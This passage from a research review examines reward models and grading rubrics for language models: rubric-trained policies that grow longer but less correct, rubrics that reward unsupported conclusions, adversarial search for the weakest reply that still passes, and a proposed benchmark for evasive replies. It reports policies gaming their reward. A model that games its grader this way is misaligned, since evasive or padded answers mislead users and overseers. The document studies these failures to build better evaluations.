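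Training with a stronger grader did not solve the second problem. When the three leading models judged medical responses using the rubrics, they rated the trained policy higher than the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they rated the original model higher on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

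The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing this balance would stop the decline, so they haven't established the cause. The judges who worked without rubrics were also language models, but a bias towards long answers can't explain their preference, because training had made the responses longer.

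Developers can look for such gaps before training. *Rubricon* (2026) has a language model write the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion, and suggests that the model be vague and evasive. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) used a similar attack on rubrics for 400 prompts and took a poor answer that passed as evidence that the rubric was missing something. On the longer rubric for Rome, an attack like this could produce the list of ten causes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't train on one fixed rubric.

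### Rubrics for questions the evidence can't settle

A rubric can also reward the wrong conclusion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. A reply that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply that no probability could be worked out scored 36.

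The researchers had 11 models write rubrics and another model attack them. A rubric failed if an unsupported reply scored at least as high as the honest one. Failure rates on the main set of 150 tasks ranged from 8 to 26 percent, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. Rubrics by three Claude models failed on 52 to 60 percent of the tasks with insufficient evidence, but on none of those with a false premise. These models were apparently better at spotting a contradiction than at recognizing that the evidence was inconclusive.

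On a set of 45 harder tasks, generated rubrics failed between 36 and 98 percent of the time. Rubrics based on a prepared list of what the evidence did and didn't support never failed. This suggests that the main difficulty is knowing what would settle the question, since the judge could apply a good standard once it had one. But the comparison favours the prepared rubrics, because the same list determined which replies counted as unsupported. The exact rates are also uncertain, since changing only the model that checked replies against the list raised the failure rate for one set of rubrics from 33 to 76 percent.

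Rubrics did better when nothing was trying to exploit them. Qin and colleagues had a model that hadn't seen the rubrics write five replies to each of 18 hard tasks. On 13 tasks, at least one reply was honest, and the highest-scoring reply was honest every time. The other five tasks had no honest replies. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a rubric may work for choosing among a few ordinary replies and still fail when a policy searches for its weaknesses.

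### Reasoning before the verdict

Generative reward models can write their own criteria while they judge, but this doesn't always help. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy was 57.0 percent without a rubric and 50.6 percent with one it had written itself. In a sample of failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34 percent) and rigid or unsuitable ones (24 percent). The model had written the rubric from the prompt alone, so it couldn't anticipate what would distinguish the responses.

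Yue and colleagues raised accuracy to 70.5 percent with a reusable guide for each subject area. They developed each guide from 100 labelled cases in the same benchmark, so the guides may partly reflect the benchmark's conventions. Training a model to reason before it judges does not guarantee high accuracy either. A version of RM-R1, a reward model trained this way, scored 47.3 percent, below the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, though that version was built on an older Qwen model.

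Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, begin with the responses instead. Their reward model judges a pair in four stages:

1. It lists differences between the responses and labels each one material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

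The training reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the stated reasons are. For a correct verdict, the reward measures how well the reasons match a reference list, so reasons that fully match three of four items earn 0.75. Each reason can match only one item, and reasons beyond a set limit don't count, so vague reasons and long lists don't earn extra credit.

A reward model can become more accurate while its reasons get worse, and benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal the decline. In the experiments, on comparisons where human annotators agreed, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy slightly, from 74.5 to 75.1 percent. But the share of the reference evidence that the model found fell from 68 to 54 percent, and correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 10.8 to 22.5 percent. With the combined reward, accuracy was 77.7 percent, the model found 80 percent of the evidence,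 and unsupported correct verdicts fell to 4.6 percent.

However, the definition of a material difference doesn't cover whether a response settles the question. The evasive reply about Rome contains no factual error or invalid argument, and it breaks no instruction unless "answer the question" counts as one. RightDiff could therefore treat the reply's main weakness, its evasiveness, as immaterial. Developers could easily add this criterion to the definition, but the training process also discards examples in which the verdict disagrees with the human label. If annotators had preferred the evasive reply, only explanations favouring it would remain.

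### Finding out why a reply scored well

An ordinary reward model outputs scores without explanations, but researchers can test possible explanations by editing the responses. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest traits that might explain why one response scored higher than another. A second model adds the suggested trait to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the trait raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

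Training on the results of such tests raised the pass rate of explanations for one reward model from 32 to 48 percent. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36 percent of the time. Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed in at least one direction.

For another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six traits that raised scores without necessarily improving the answer, including going beyond the request, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Other reward models give lower scores to plain hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure", so a reply's score may depend as much on how it expresses doubt as on whether it does.

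One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a trait is superficial. A user says that a model's accuracy should be around 70 percent, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. A suspect reply adds a claim of 80 to 90 percent confidence, which nothing in the prompt supports. But "about 70 percent, give or take 2 points" also quantifies uncertainty and is arguably the best answer. A reward model trained to ignore precise statements of uncertainty could undervalue that answer.

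He and colleagues also retrained RM-Mistral-7B on examples aimed at these traits. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised the score to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the traits.

### A test of resolution

The same method could test whether a reward model recognises a settled question. Experts would write a resolving, a partial and an evasive reply to each prompt, with the same length, layout, tone and number of facts. The replies should differ only in how far they settle the prompt:

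| Kind of prompt | Example | Resolving reply | Partial reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-answer | Write a metaphor about time | A finished metaphor | Advice on which images would suit one |
| Ambiguous | Who played Annie? | The actress in each film, with its year | One actress, with her film and other details about it |
| Contested | Is it better to be feared or loved? | The conditions that favour each, and why | Some advantages of being feared |
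| Unanswerable | Does P equal NP? | The problem is open, with what a proof would have to show | An accurate definition of P and NP |

Several annotators would judge whether each reply settles the prompt and, separately, which reply they prefer. If they recognise the reply that settles the prompt but prefer the evasive one, the fault is in the preferences, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce it. If they prefer the reply that settles the prompt but the reward model doesn't score it higher, the fault is in the reward model. On contested prompts, the annotators should hold different views, and the test should include good replies that reach opposite verdicts.

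A reward model would pass a prompt if it scored the three replies in the right order, which would happen one time in six with random scores. With 100 prompts of each kind, a pass rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Experts may not be able to make the replies equally polished, so the test should also score the same replies under different prompts, as *RMGAP* does. For example, an account of Machiavelli's view resolves a student's question about Machiavelli but gives a manager only partial insight, while practical advice on managing people does the reverse. A reward model that judged only style would prefer the same reply under both prompts, so it would be right exactly half the time.

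No published benchmark appears to combine these features. *RMGAP* deliberately varies style and length. *ImpossibleRubrics* has unanswerable tasks and 48 answerable ones for comparison, but doesn't match replies for length. *MoReBench* is the closest precedent for matched replies. Experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, and the rubrics gave the three levels significantly different scores. But the experts varied overall quality, not whether an argument settled the dilemma, and the study tested rubrics applied by an LLM judge, not a reward model trained on human preferences.
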